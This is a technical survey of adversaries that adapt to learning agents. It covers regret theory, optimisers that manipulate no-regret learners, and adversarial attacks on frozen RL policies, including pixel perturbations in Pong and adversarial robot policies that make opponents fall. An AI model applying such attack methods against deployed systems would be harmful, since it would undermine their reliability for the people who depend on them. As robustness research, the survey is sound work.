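# Adversaries That Adapt to a Learner: Adversarial Policy Gradients, Meta-Learning and Deception

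## Learners, adversaries and the ways an adversary can adapt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Much of the field assumes that nothing in the agent's environment is trying to help or harm it. In adversarial settings, the environment contains a second agent, the adversary, which benefits when the first does badly. The adversary may be an opponent at poker, or a program that engineers train to find out how their own system fails. Some adversaries use a fixed attack prepared in advance, while others learn and adapt as the agent they are attacking changes.

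The difference matters a great deal for testing. Engineers who harden a system against known attacks, and then find that those attacks fail, have learned much more about those attacks than about an attacker who studies the hardened system and starts again. Game theorists were analysing players who respond to each other's past moves by the early 1950s. The same problem has since turned up with simulated robots, Go programs and language models, and a few terms are enough to describe nearly all of it.

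### Games, returns and best responses

The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe the two-player version by a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player ($r^1$ and $r^2$), transition probabilities and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step both players choose an action at the same time. Each collects a reward that depends on the state and on both actions, and the game moves to a new state with a probability that also depends on both. Player $i$ wants a high expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, and "expected" means averaged over chance and over the players' own random choices. If $r^i_k$ stands for the reward at step $k$, the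 return is

$$r^i_0+\gamma r^i_1+\gamma^2 r^i_2+\cdots$$

A policy is a rule that maps what a player observes to probabilities over its actions. In modern work, a policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the network's weights.

The game is zero-sum if the two rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Without that restriction, it is general-sum. Poker between two people is zero-sum. Two cars meeting at a junction are in a general-sum game, since both lose from a crash. An adversary can operate in either kind of game, because it can gain by harming the other player even if its gain doesn't equal that player's loss.

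A best response is a policy with the highest expected return against a given opponent policy. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected return, called the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gets against it, on average, than at equilibrium. If a policy has zero exploitability, no opponent can expect to get more than its equilibrium return against it, but the policy may still fail to exploit a weak opponent.

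To find a best response, one freezes the parameters of the victim, the agent under attack. The victim is then a fixed part of the environment, so the adversary faces a single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning can address. An exact best response is out of reach in large games (no-limit poker for two players has around $10^{160}$ decision points), so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to approximate one. The paper also shows, in a small game called Leduc poker, that ordinary matches can understate an agent's weakness. An agent trained with a standard algorithm lost about 0.72 points a game to a strong opponent, but its exploitability, averaged over the two seats, was about 2.4 points a game, slightly worse than that of a player who acts at random.

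A learned attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack demonstrates a real weakness, but an attack may fail either because the victim is robust or because the attacker was poorly trained.

### The policy gradient

Most adversaries of this sort, and most of their victims, learn by following a policy gradient: the direction in which to change a policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise its expected return. In its basic form it is

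$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$ is how much better that action does than the policy's average in that state. The gradient of the log-probability points towards parameters that make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage gives a larger update for actions that did much better than average and reverses the update for actions that did worse. The algorithm plays some games, averages these products over the sample, changes the parameters by a small step in that direction and plays again.

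*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which adds a clipping rule. The rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (say 20%) from its old value, so that the algorithm can take several update steps on one batch of play without making the policy much worse.

The expectation in the formula assumes that the world stays fixed while $\theta$ changes. This assumption fails when the opponent is also learning. A naive learner still follows its own gradient and treats the opponent as fixed.

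### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning trains an agent to adapt well. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot cook. The robot practices in many training kitchens and is rewarded for how quickly it learns to cook well in each. A robot trained in a single kitchen would need long practice in every customer's home. The inner loop adapts the robot to one kitchen, using a function $f_\theta$ that turns experience $\mathcal{D}$ into policy parameters $\phi=f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The outer loop improves how the robot adapts by tuning $\theta$ to raise the returns of the resulting policies.

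Two designs are common. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), the inner loop is a policy gradient step from a shared starting point, $\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\nabla J(\phi_0)$ with step size $\alpha$, and the outer loop moves the starting point $\phi_0$ so that one such step helps as much as possible. In RL², the policy is a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory with each new observation. The memory persists through a trial of several episodes (an episode is one play of the game from start to finish), and all the adaptation happens in it. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this kind of inner loop can keep learning while the network's weights are frozen.

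"Adapt" covers two processes. An agent can change its weights between episodes, as in ordinary training. It can also keep its weights and react to what has happened so far, as a poker player does on noticing that an opponent bluffs too often. A victim or adversary with frozen weights can still react within an episode in this way if it has a memory. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) distinguishes Markov policies, which depend only on the current state, from general policies, which can depend on the entire history of play. Beck and colleagues note that RL² can adapt at every step but may generalise poorly to tasks unlike those it trained on, whereas MAML can, under some conditions, keep improving on an unfamiliar task through its gradient step. A meta-learned adversary's tasks are the learners it practises on, so it too may do poorly against a new kind of learner.

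### Four kinds of adversary

A fixed attack is chosen in advance and does not change in response to the defence. Examples include a stored list of inputs that once fooled a system and a trained adversary network that is run unaltered against a later version of its victim.

A retrained adversary is optimised afresh against each new version of the victim. In experiments with simulated robots described in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), researchers trained an adversary against a fixed victim, then fine-tuned the victim until it withstood that adversary. Running the same attack method again produced a new adversary that beat the fine-tuned victim in a different way.

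A co-adapting adversary updates while the learner also updates, each reacting to the other's latest policy. It may be short-sighted, following its own gradient against the learner's current policy. A learning-aware adversary chooses its behaviour for its effect on the learner's future updates. It may accept a poor result now because of how that result will change the learner's policy. This is called opponent shaping. "Adaptive adversary" loosely means any adversary other than a fixed attack, so claims about robustness to "adaptive" adversaries are hard to interpret without knowing which kind the tester used.

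### Matching pennies

A children's game is enough to show how the four differ. Two players each show one side of a coin. The learner wins a point if the sides match, and the adversary wins a point if they differ. At equilibrium both choose at random with even odds, and neither gains on average.

Suppose the learner counts the adversary's past moves and shows whichever side the adversary has shown more often. If the counts are equal, as they are before the first round, the learner shows tails. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the name comes from each player acting as if the opponent followed a fixed strategy, even though the opponent is adapting.

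The fixed attack is to show heads every time. It wins the first round because the learner opens with tails. From the second round on, the record favours heads, so the learner shows heads and the attack loses every round.

Suppose the attackers stop after round 10, freeze a copy of the learner and train a new adversary against it. The record stands at ten heads to none, so the frozen copy always shows heads, and the best response is to show tails every time. Against the live learner, the new adversary wins rounds 11 to 20, which brings the record to ten heads and ten tails. The learner breaks the tie with tails, so the adversary loses round 21 and every round after it until the attackers retrain it. An evaluator would therefore call the attack devastating after watching only rounds 11 to 20, but harmless after watching only rounds 21 to 30.

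A co-adapting adversary could also use fictitious play, showing the opposite of the side the learner has shown most often, or heads when the counts are level. The lead then swings back and forth as the adversary wins one round, the learner the next two, the adversary three, the learner four, and so on. The runs lengthen, but the average gain per round shrinks towards zero. This fits a theorem Julia Robinson proved in 1951. As *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) states it, when both sides of a zero-sum game use fictitious play, the frequencies of their moves approach the set of equilibria, however they break ties.

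That guarantee holds only if both players follow the rule. A learning-aware adversary knows how the learner counts and breaks ties, and always shows the side that has appeared less often, or heads when the counts are equal.

| Round | Adversary's past moves | Learner shows | Adversary shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | tails | heads | adversary |
| 2 | 1 heads, 0 tails | heads | tails | adversary |
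| 3 | 1 heads, 1 tails | tails | heads | adversary |
| 4 | 2 heads, 1 tails | heads | tails | adversary |

The pattern repeats, and the learner never wins a round. The adversary follows a fixed rule, with no weights to update, that only reacts to the history. Knowing the tie-break in advance helps the adversary little if the learner always breaks ties the same way, because losing one round is enough to reveal it. If the learner tosses a fair coin at each tie, the adversary can win only half of the tied rounds on average. Ties come up every second round, so it still wins three rounds in four.

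Matching pennies is an easy case for the learning-aware adversary because its winning move also sets up the next win. It never has to give up immediate payoff to influence the learner, and an adversary retrained before every round would choose the same moves. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, give a general-sum game in which influence does require giving up immediate payoff. One player knows both sides' payoffs and knows that the other uses a version of fictitious play. If both use it, the informed player earns 6 a round. If she always plays her second action, the opponent settles on a reply that gives her 7. Her best plan is to play her first action one round in six. She earns 10 instead of 15 in that round, but playing it keeps the opponent on the reply that gives her 15 in the other five. Her average is 14.17, while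 the opponent's drops from 10 to about 7.8. The plan relies on the opponent breaking ties in her favour. An adversary that considered only the opponent's present policy would never accept the lower payoff.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary can read the victim's weights and compute exactly how a small change of input would alter the output, while in a black-box attack it sees only the outputs. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained is an intermediate case, because while planning it could query how the victim's policy would act in positions that had not yet arisen. Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some edit the victim's observations directly, while others, like Gleave's robots, act in the same environment as the victim and can change what the victim sees only by moving.

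An attacker with a copy of a learner's current weights can predict its current moves but may not know how the next update will change them. An attacker who knows only the learning rule can still do very well, as *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows for symmetric games like rock-paper-scissors. The attacker sees the learner's moves but is never told the payoffs or who won. The learner uses Follow-the-Leader, the same rule as in the pennies game, which picks the action that would have done best against the attacker's moves so far. The attacker plays its first action once, its second three times, its third nine times and so on. Each action comes to dominate the attacker's record, so the learner must respond with an action that beats it. The attacker records these responses to learn which actions beat which, then infers from the learner's choices how to predict the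 next one. With a constant number of actions, the number of rounds the attacker fails to win grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds played.

The result depends on the opponent being deterministic. Blum and Dutz note that a learner that randomises may keep its regret low, where regret is how far its earnings fall short of those of the best single action in hindsight. The attacker can then hope for no more than the value of the game. Blum and Dutz also show that when the attacker knows neither the payoffs nor the opponent's rule, there may be no strategy that guarantees it a positive average. For example, one opponent might always play the best reply to the attacker's last move, and another the worst. Either is easy to beat once identified, but an attacker who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell them apart, because the first opponent in one game behaves exactly like the second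 in the same game with wins and losses reversed.

In most of this literature, "deceptive" describes behaviour that leads an observer to a false belief, without implying intent. Formal models define this notion precisely in several ways. The adversary in the table is deceptive in this sense. It alternates between heads and tails, so its moves are perfectly predictable, but the learner looks only at how often each has occurred and estimates the same probabilities as for a fair coin. The adversary follows a two-line rule that does not represent what the learner believes.

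## Online learning theory on adversaries that react, 2012–2019

The learner in the pennies game lost every round because its opponent could predict its moves. Randomising is an old remedy for this in online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions without knowing what the other side will do. The field's standard measure of a learner's performance, regret, works well against an opponent who ignores the learner but can be badly misleading when the opponent reacts.

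### External regret

Suppose a learner chooses one of $k$ actions in each of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it chooses $X_t$ and incurs a loss $f_t(X_t)$ between 0 and 1 (a loss is a reward with the sign reversed). External regret, the kind met in the previous section, is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y)$$

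A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every sequence of losses, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why no deterministic learner can achieve this. As in the pennies game, an adversary who can predict each choice can give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

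Randomised learners can make their average regret shrink towards zero. Exponential weights (also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights) gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs and picks actions in proportion to their weights. With $k$ actions and $T$ rounds, its average regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, which is under 0.02 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. This method requires knowing what every action would have paid. In the harder "bandit" setting, where the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, an algorithm called EXP3 also achieves total regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

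### When the losses depend on the learner

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) model an adversary that chooses all its loss functions before play begins. Each function takes the learner's whole history of actions as input, so the loss in round $t$ is $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$. An oblivious adversary's losses depend only on the current action, while an adaptive adversary's may also depend on earlier actions.

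In online learning theory, "adaptive" therefore has a broader meaning than it would for an engineer. A frozen adversary network that reacts to the learner's earlier moves is an adaptive adversary in this sense, though it is a fixed attack in the previous section's terms. The two-line rule that won at matching pennies is also an adaptive adversary.

Against an oblivious adversary, external regret means what it seems to mean. If the learner had played $y$ throughout, its total loss really would have been $\sum_t f_t(y)$. Against an adaptive adversary, the usual definition compares the learner's loss with

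$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$$

Standard regret compares the learner's loss with the loss from playing a fixed action $y$ in every round while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner's actual moves. No learner could play this way, because the adversary would react to $y$ instead. A learner can even lower its regret by raising the loss it is compared against. Suppose one action always provokes the adversary to assign the maximum loss to every action in the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs the maximum loss, but so does every alternative in the comparison, so its regret stays near zero.

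*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the opposite error, in which sensible play looks bad. If the learner's last two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they were different, it earns nothing. Sticking to one action earns 1/2 a round, and no strategy averages more in the long run, because the learner earns nothing in the round after each switch that earns 1. Yet in each round the other action would have earned 1, so the external regret of sticking to one action is about $T/2$. A learner that alternates on every round earns nothing and has no external regret.

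The same paper states a stronger theorem, that on some sequences any play that does well by one measure must do badly by the other. The example does not show this, because a learner that plays each action twice before switching also averages 1/2 and has no regret on either measure.

### Policy regret and the first move

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed comparing the learner with what would have happened if it had played differently from the start. Policy regret is

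$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

The second term now includes the adversary's reactions to a learner that always plays $y$. For an oblivious adversary, the two kinds of regret are equal.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. For any learner, let $y$ be the action it is most likely to choose in round 1, and let $p \geq 1/k$ be the probability that it chooses $y$. The adversary assigns zero loss to every action in round 1. If the learner chose $y$, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in all later rounds. Otherwise, all later losses are zero. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss. Policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which grows in proportion to $T$. External regret is zero because all actions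 have the same loss in each round.

The adversary does not need to know the learner's algorithm, because picking $y$ at random still gives an expected policy regret of $(T-1)/k$. The learner's first move determines every later loss, so nothing it finds out afterwards can help.

A less contrived adversary can do similar damage to a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe one that copies EXP3's calculations and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3 moves towards choosing uniformly at random among the $k$ actions and keeps losing about $1/k$ a round. A player who always chose the same action would lose less and less, because the adversary's copy of EXP3 would give that action an ever smaller probability.

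### Adversaries that forget

The impossibility proof relies on an adversary whose losses keep depending on the learner's action in round 1, however long the game runs. An adversary is $m$-memory-bounded if the loss it assigns in any round depends only on the learner's current action and the $m$ actions before it. A simple example with $m=1$ is an adversary that adds an extra loss whenever the learner changes action.

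Mini-batching turns an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret against such adversaries. The new algorithm divides play into batches of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$. The original algorithm chooses one action at the start of each batch, and the new algorithm plays it in every round of that batch. The original algorithm then receives the average loss over the batch and updates as if a single round had passed.

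After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played that action for ever. The comparison can be wrong only in the first $m$ rounds of each batch. There are about $T/\tau$ batches, so the total error is at most $mT/\tau$. The original algorithm has some regret $R(T/\tau)$ over the batches, and each batch counts for $\tau$ rounds. Leftover rounds add at most $\tau$. Altogether, policy regret is at most

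$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, which increases the first. If $R$ grows like a square root, as it does for EXP3, the first term grows like $\sqrt{T\tau}$. A batch length of about $T^{1/3}$ balances the two terms, and policy regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the batch length for a million rounds is 100, and the regret is around 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Ordinary regret over a million rounds would be around 1,000. The learner doesn't need to know $m$, although the constant in the bound grows with $m$.

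Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether a better method could beat $T^{2/3}$. The answer came from studying learners that are penalized for switching actions. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), proved that a bandit learner with such penalties must suffer regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$ on some loss sequences, if losses may drift outside a fixed range. In their construction, the learner can find out which action is better only by switching between them, which incurs penalties. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), extended the bound to losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that sees the losses of all actions can still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found that the exact rate for a fixed number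 of actions is $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$, so simple batching is slightly worse than the best possible method.

The bounded-memory assumption excludes many opponents of interest, including most that learn. A player using fictitious play, for example, counts every past move, so the first move still has some influence after a million rounds.

### Playing for profit against a learner

The adversaries in these proofs are designed to make the learner's regret large, but a real opponent is more likely to want a high payoff for itself. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that two players who both use stable no-regret algorithms also both have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if its play changes only slightly when the opponent changes a few moves. Exponential weights and EXP3 are stable in this sense, so two learners using them can play each other without running into the worst cases above.

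Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, considered games in which only one player learns this way. The other player, called the optimiser, plans its moves over the whole game to earn as much as possible. It is a learning-aware adversary in the previous section's terms, though in some games what it wants may also suit the learner.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most the optimiser can earn in a single round if it must announce its strategy first. The strategy may be a random mixture of actions, and the learner plays a best response to it, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. $V$ is at least the optimiser's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

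The optimiser can secure an average payoff as close to $V$ as it likes against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. It plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly better for the learner than any other. Each wrong reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner replies wrongly must shrink towards zero.

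The optimiser can sometimes get more than $V$ by changing its play over time, but not in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, or in any game where the learner has only two actions. Matching pennies meets both conditions, so an opponent can beat a fictitious-play learner there only because fictitious play is deterministic and has high regret.

Deng and colleagues use a small game to prove that, with three actions, the optimiser can do better against a large class of no-regret algorithms known as mean-based, which includes exponential weights and EXP3. These algorithms almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the highest. In the game's payoff table below, each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.01 stands for a small number that Deng and colleagues set according to how closely the learner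 keeps to the action with the highest total so far.

| Optimiser's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's only positive payoff comes from Bottom against Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimiser −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

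The optimiser now plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. Ties affect only a round or two, so the calculation leaves them out.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns per round | Totals at the end for Left, Mid and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −5,000, 0 |
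| 5,001 to 5,050 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −4,950, 0 |
| 5,051 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −4,950, 0, 0 |

In the first phase the optimiser scores nothing, but Mid's total falls far behind. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds. Mid is now the learner's best response and gives it 1 a round, but Mid's total takes the rest of the game to catch up. Meanwhile the learner plays Right and the optimiser collects 2 a round. The optimiser finishes with 9,900, an average of 0.99 in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. As the game gets longer and the small number shrinks, the average approaches 1.

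The learner earns exactly 0 over the whole game, and playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0. Its external regret is zero, even though it played the wrong action for almost half the game.

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed that a seller in a repeated auction with a mean-based bidder can give the item away in early rounds and overcharge later. The bidder keeps paying because its bids did well in the past. By timing these periods carefully, the seller can take almost all the value of the trade. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues extended the result to auctions with several such bidders in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023).

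### Why swap regret protects the learner

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is the most a learner could have gained, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one action with another, choosing the replacement separately for each action. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$, swap regret is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_t(\pi(X_t))-u_t(X_t)\big)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all rules that assign a replacement to each action. In the game above, replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner 4,950, so its swap regret is large although its external regret is zero.

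Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't average more than $V$ per round against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimiser's moves average to some mixed strategy. If Right were not a best response to that mixture, replacing it with a better action would produce a large gain, and low swap regret allows this in only a few rounds. So in nearly all rounds, the learner's action is a best response to the optimiser's average play in that group, and by the definition of $V$, an optimiser facing a best response earns at most $V$. The result for two actions also follows, because a learner with two actions and no external regret has no swap regret.

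In 2005, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build an algorithm with low swap regret from any ordinary no-regret algorithm. With $N$ actions and $T$ rounds, the bound on swap regret grows like $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for ordinary regret. A learner with many actions therefore needs more rounds to gain this protection.

### Which learners are safe, up to 2026

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is necessary, as well as sufficient, to stop an optimiser from earning much more than its Stackelberg value. If an algorithm can suffer swap regret $R$ on some sequence, there is a game in which an optimiser earns $R/2$ more in total than its Stackelberg value allows. The game is constructed for the proof and gives the optimiser $2^N$ actions, so the result doesn't mean that the algorithm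 is exploitable in any particular game.

A learner with private information is harder to protect. In a Bayesian game the learner has a type that the optimiser can't see, such as how much a bidder values the item. Running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not always protect the learner, because Mansour and colleagues give a game in which an optimiser still beats the Stackelberg value. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low caps the optimiser at that value. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) uses the same cap for repeated Bayesian games in general. The known method's computation grows quickly with the number of types, because it has to consider $N^C$ plans for $C$ types.

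An algorithm that is safe from manipulation also doesn't necessarily earn the most. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) calls an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible optimiser and clearly better against some. Every no-swap-regret algorithm meets this standard, while exponential weights does not in some games. Many other algorithms also meet it, however, and in some contract problems both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. A learner with some idea of what its opponent wants may therefore prefer something other than a no-swap-regret algorithm, and *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives an efficient way to compute the best no-regret algorithm for a given distribution over the optimiser's payoffs. Without such knowledge, low swap regret seems the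 sensible default, because any outcome an optimiser can bring about against a no-swap-regret learner is one it could also bring about against every other no-regret learner (*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, 2025).

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that finding a nearly optimal plan against a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general-sum games, even for an optimiser that knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. This gives the learner only weak protection, because the proof uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and an optimiser can profit from a plan that is far from optimal. In the three-action game above, switching once was enough to profit. In zero-sum games, planning is easy, because an optimiser that plays a best response to the learner's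 current mixture in each round earns a total within the learner's regret of the best possible.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers several learners facing one optimiser, like sellers on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. Even if every learner has low swap regret, the optimiser may gain by changing its play over time. The learners can prevent this if they all use certain algorithms, but those algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no set of efficient no-regret algorithms can give the same protection in all games.

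### What the theorems assume

The guaranteed limit of $V$ per round applies only when the game has enough rounds for the leftover regret to become negligible. In a short game, that regret may be worth exploiting for the opponent. The learner must also keep to one algorithm that satisfies the regret bound against everything the opponent might do. Most neural-network learners have no such bound, including those that later opponent-shaping methods exploit.

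Assumptions about what the learner and the optimiser know vary across this work. Mansour and colleagues assume the learner can work out, after each round, the payoff every action would have given, while the results of Deng and colleagues also cover learners that see only the payoffs they receive. In most of this work the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs, but *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an optimiser that must explore. It also considers a learner that can choose how much regret to allow itself and use that allowance to resist the optimiser.

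Deng and colleagues assume that the game has two players with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs, and that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of the others). Their most important assumption is that the players face the same payoffs in every round. In a Markov game, replacing an action in hindsight would change everything that followed, so swap regret has the problem that policy regret was designed to address.

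## Adversaries trained against a fixed victim, 2017–2023

A learner with low regret is protected because it keeps updating. But developers usually freeze a neural network's weights before deploying it, so an attacker can practise against one unchanging policy for millions of games. The adversaries in this section learned this way, except for an early attack that computes its moves directly from the victim's weights. Each adversary counts as a fixed attack until someone retrains it against a changed victim.

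### Noise in the observations

The exception is among the first attacks on deep reinforcement learning, which involved no opponent at all. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues borrowed a technique that makes image classifiers mislabel pictures. The attacker reads the victim's weights, finds the action $a^*$ that the victim prefers in state $s$, and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes that action less likely:

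$$\tilde s=s-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\log\pi(a^*\mid s)\big)$$

The game itself does not change. In Pong, the ball stays where it was, but the network receives a slightly wrong picture of it.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues ran an attack with this objective on a network that normally won Pong by the maximum of 21 points. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifts of at most 0.0002 made the network lose by 10 points on average. Random noise of the same size had no effect. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers entering the network rather than the picture on the screen.

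Other attacks from 2017, by Kos and Song and by Lin and colleagues, perturbed only selected frames. Sun and colleagues call attacks like Huang's myopic because they compute each perturbation separately. Blocking the victim's best move at one step may do little harm, but an attacker that plans ahead can lead the victim into a trap over several steps.

These attacks also require access that few real attackers have. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. They asked whether an opponent could cause similar failures just by acting in the same environment as the victim.

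### Folding the victim into the environment

Suppose the victim follows a frozen policy $\pi^\nu$ and the adversary takes action $a^\alpha$ in state $s$. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write the probability that the game moves to state $s'$ as

$$q^\alpha(s'\mid s,a^\alpha)=\sum_{a^\nu}\pi^\nu(a^\nu\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^\alpha,a^\nu)$$

where $P$ is the game's own transition rule. The sum averages over the victim's possible actions, so the victim becomes one more source of chance in the environment. As long as its weights stay the same, so do these probabilities. The adversary now faces a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game, and can use the ordinary policy gradient:

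$$\nabla_\theta J^\alpha(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi^\alpha_\theta(a^\alpha_t\mid s_t)\,A^\alpha(s_t,a^\alpha_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi^\alpha_\theta$ is the adversary's policy and $A^\alpha$ is its advantage, both in games against the frozen victim.

The probability of a game is the product of the adversary's action probabilities, the victim's action probabilities and the game's transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the adversary's terms depend on $\theta$, so the gradient formula has no separate term for the victim. The adversary can therefore estimate the gradient by playing games and recording the results, without seeing the victim's weights. If the victim learned from those games, its policy would also depend on $\theta$, and the formula would miss part of the effect of changing $\theta$.

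If the victim has a memory, the problem still has a single agent, but the state includes the contents of that memory, which the adversary can't see.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for two-player games between simulated robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues had created the games and released trained players in 2018. Those players had practised against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the released players had. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

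In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The adversary won 86% of games against the runner without standing up, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, never stood up either.

That approach can't work in Sumo Humans, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than Bansal's best ordinary players. The adversary did poorly in Sumo Ants, where the robots have four legs.

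To check whether the victims were failing simply because their opponent was unfamiliar, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to beat the victims there. But in Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time, so a high win rate in that game is less impressive.

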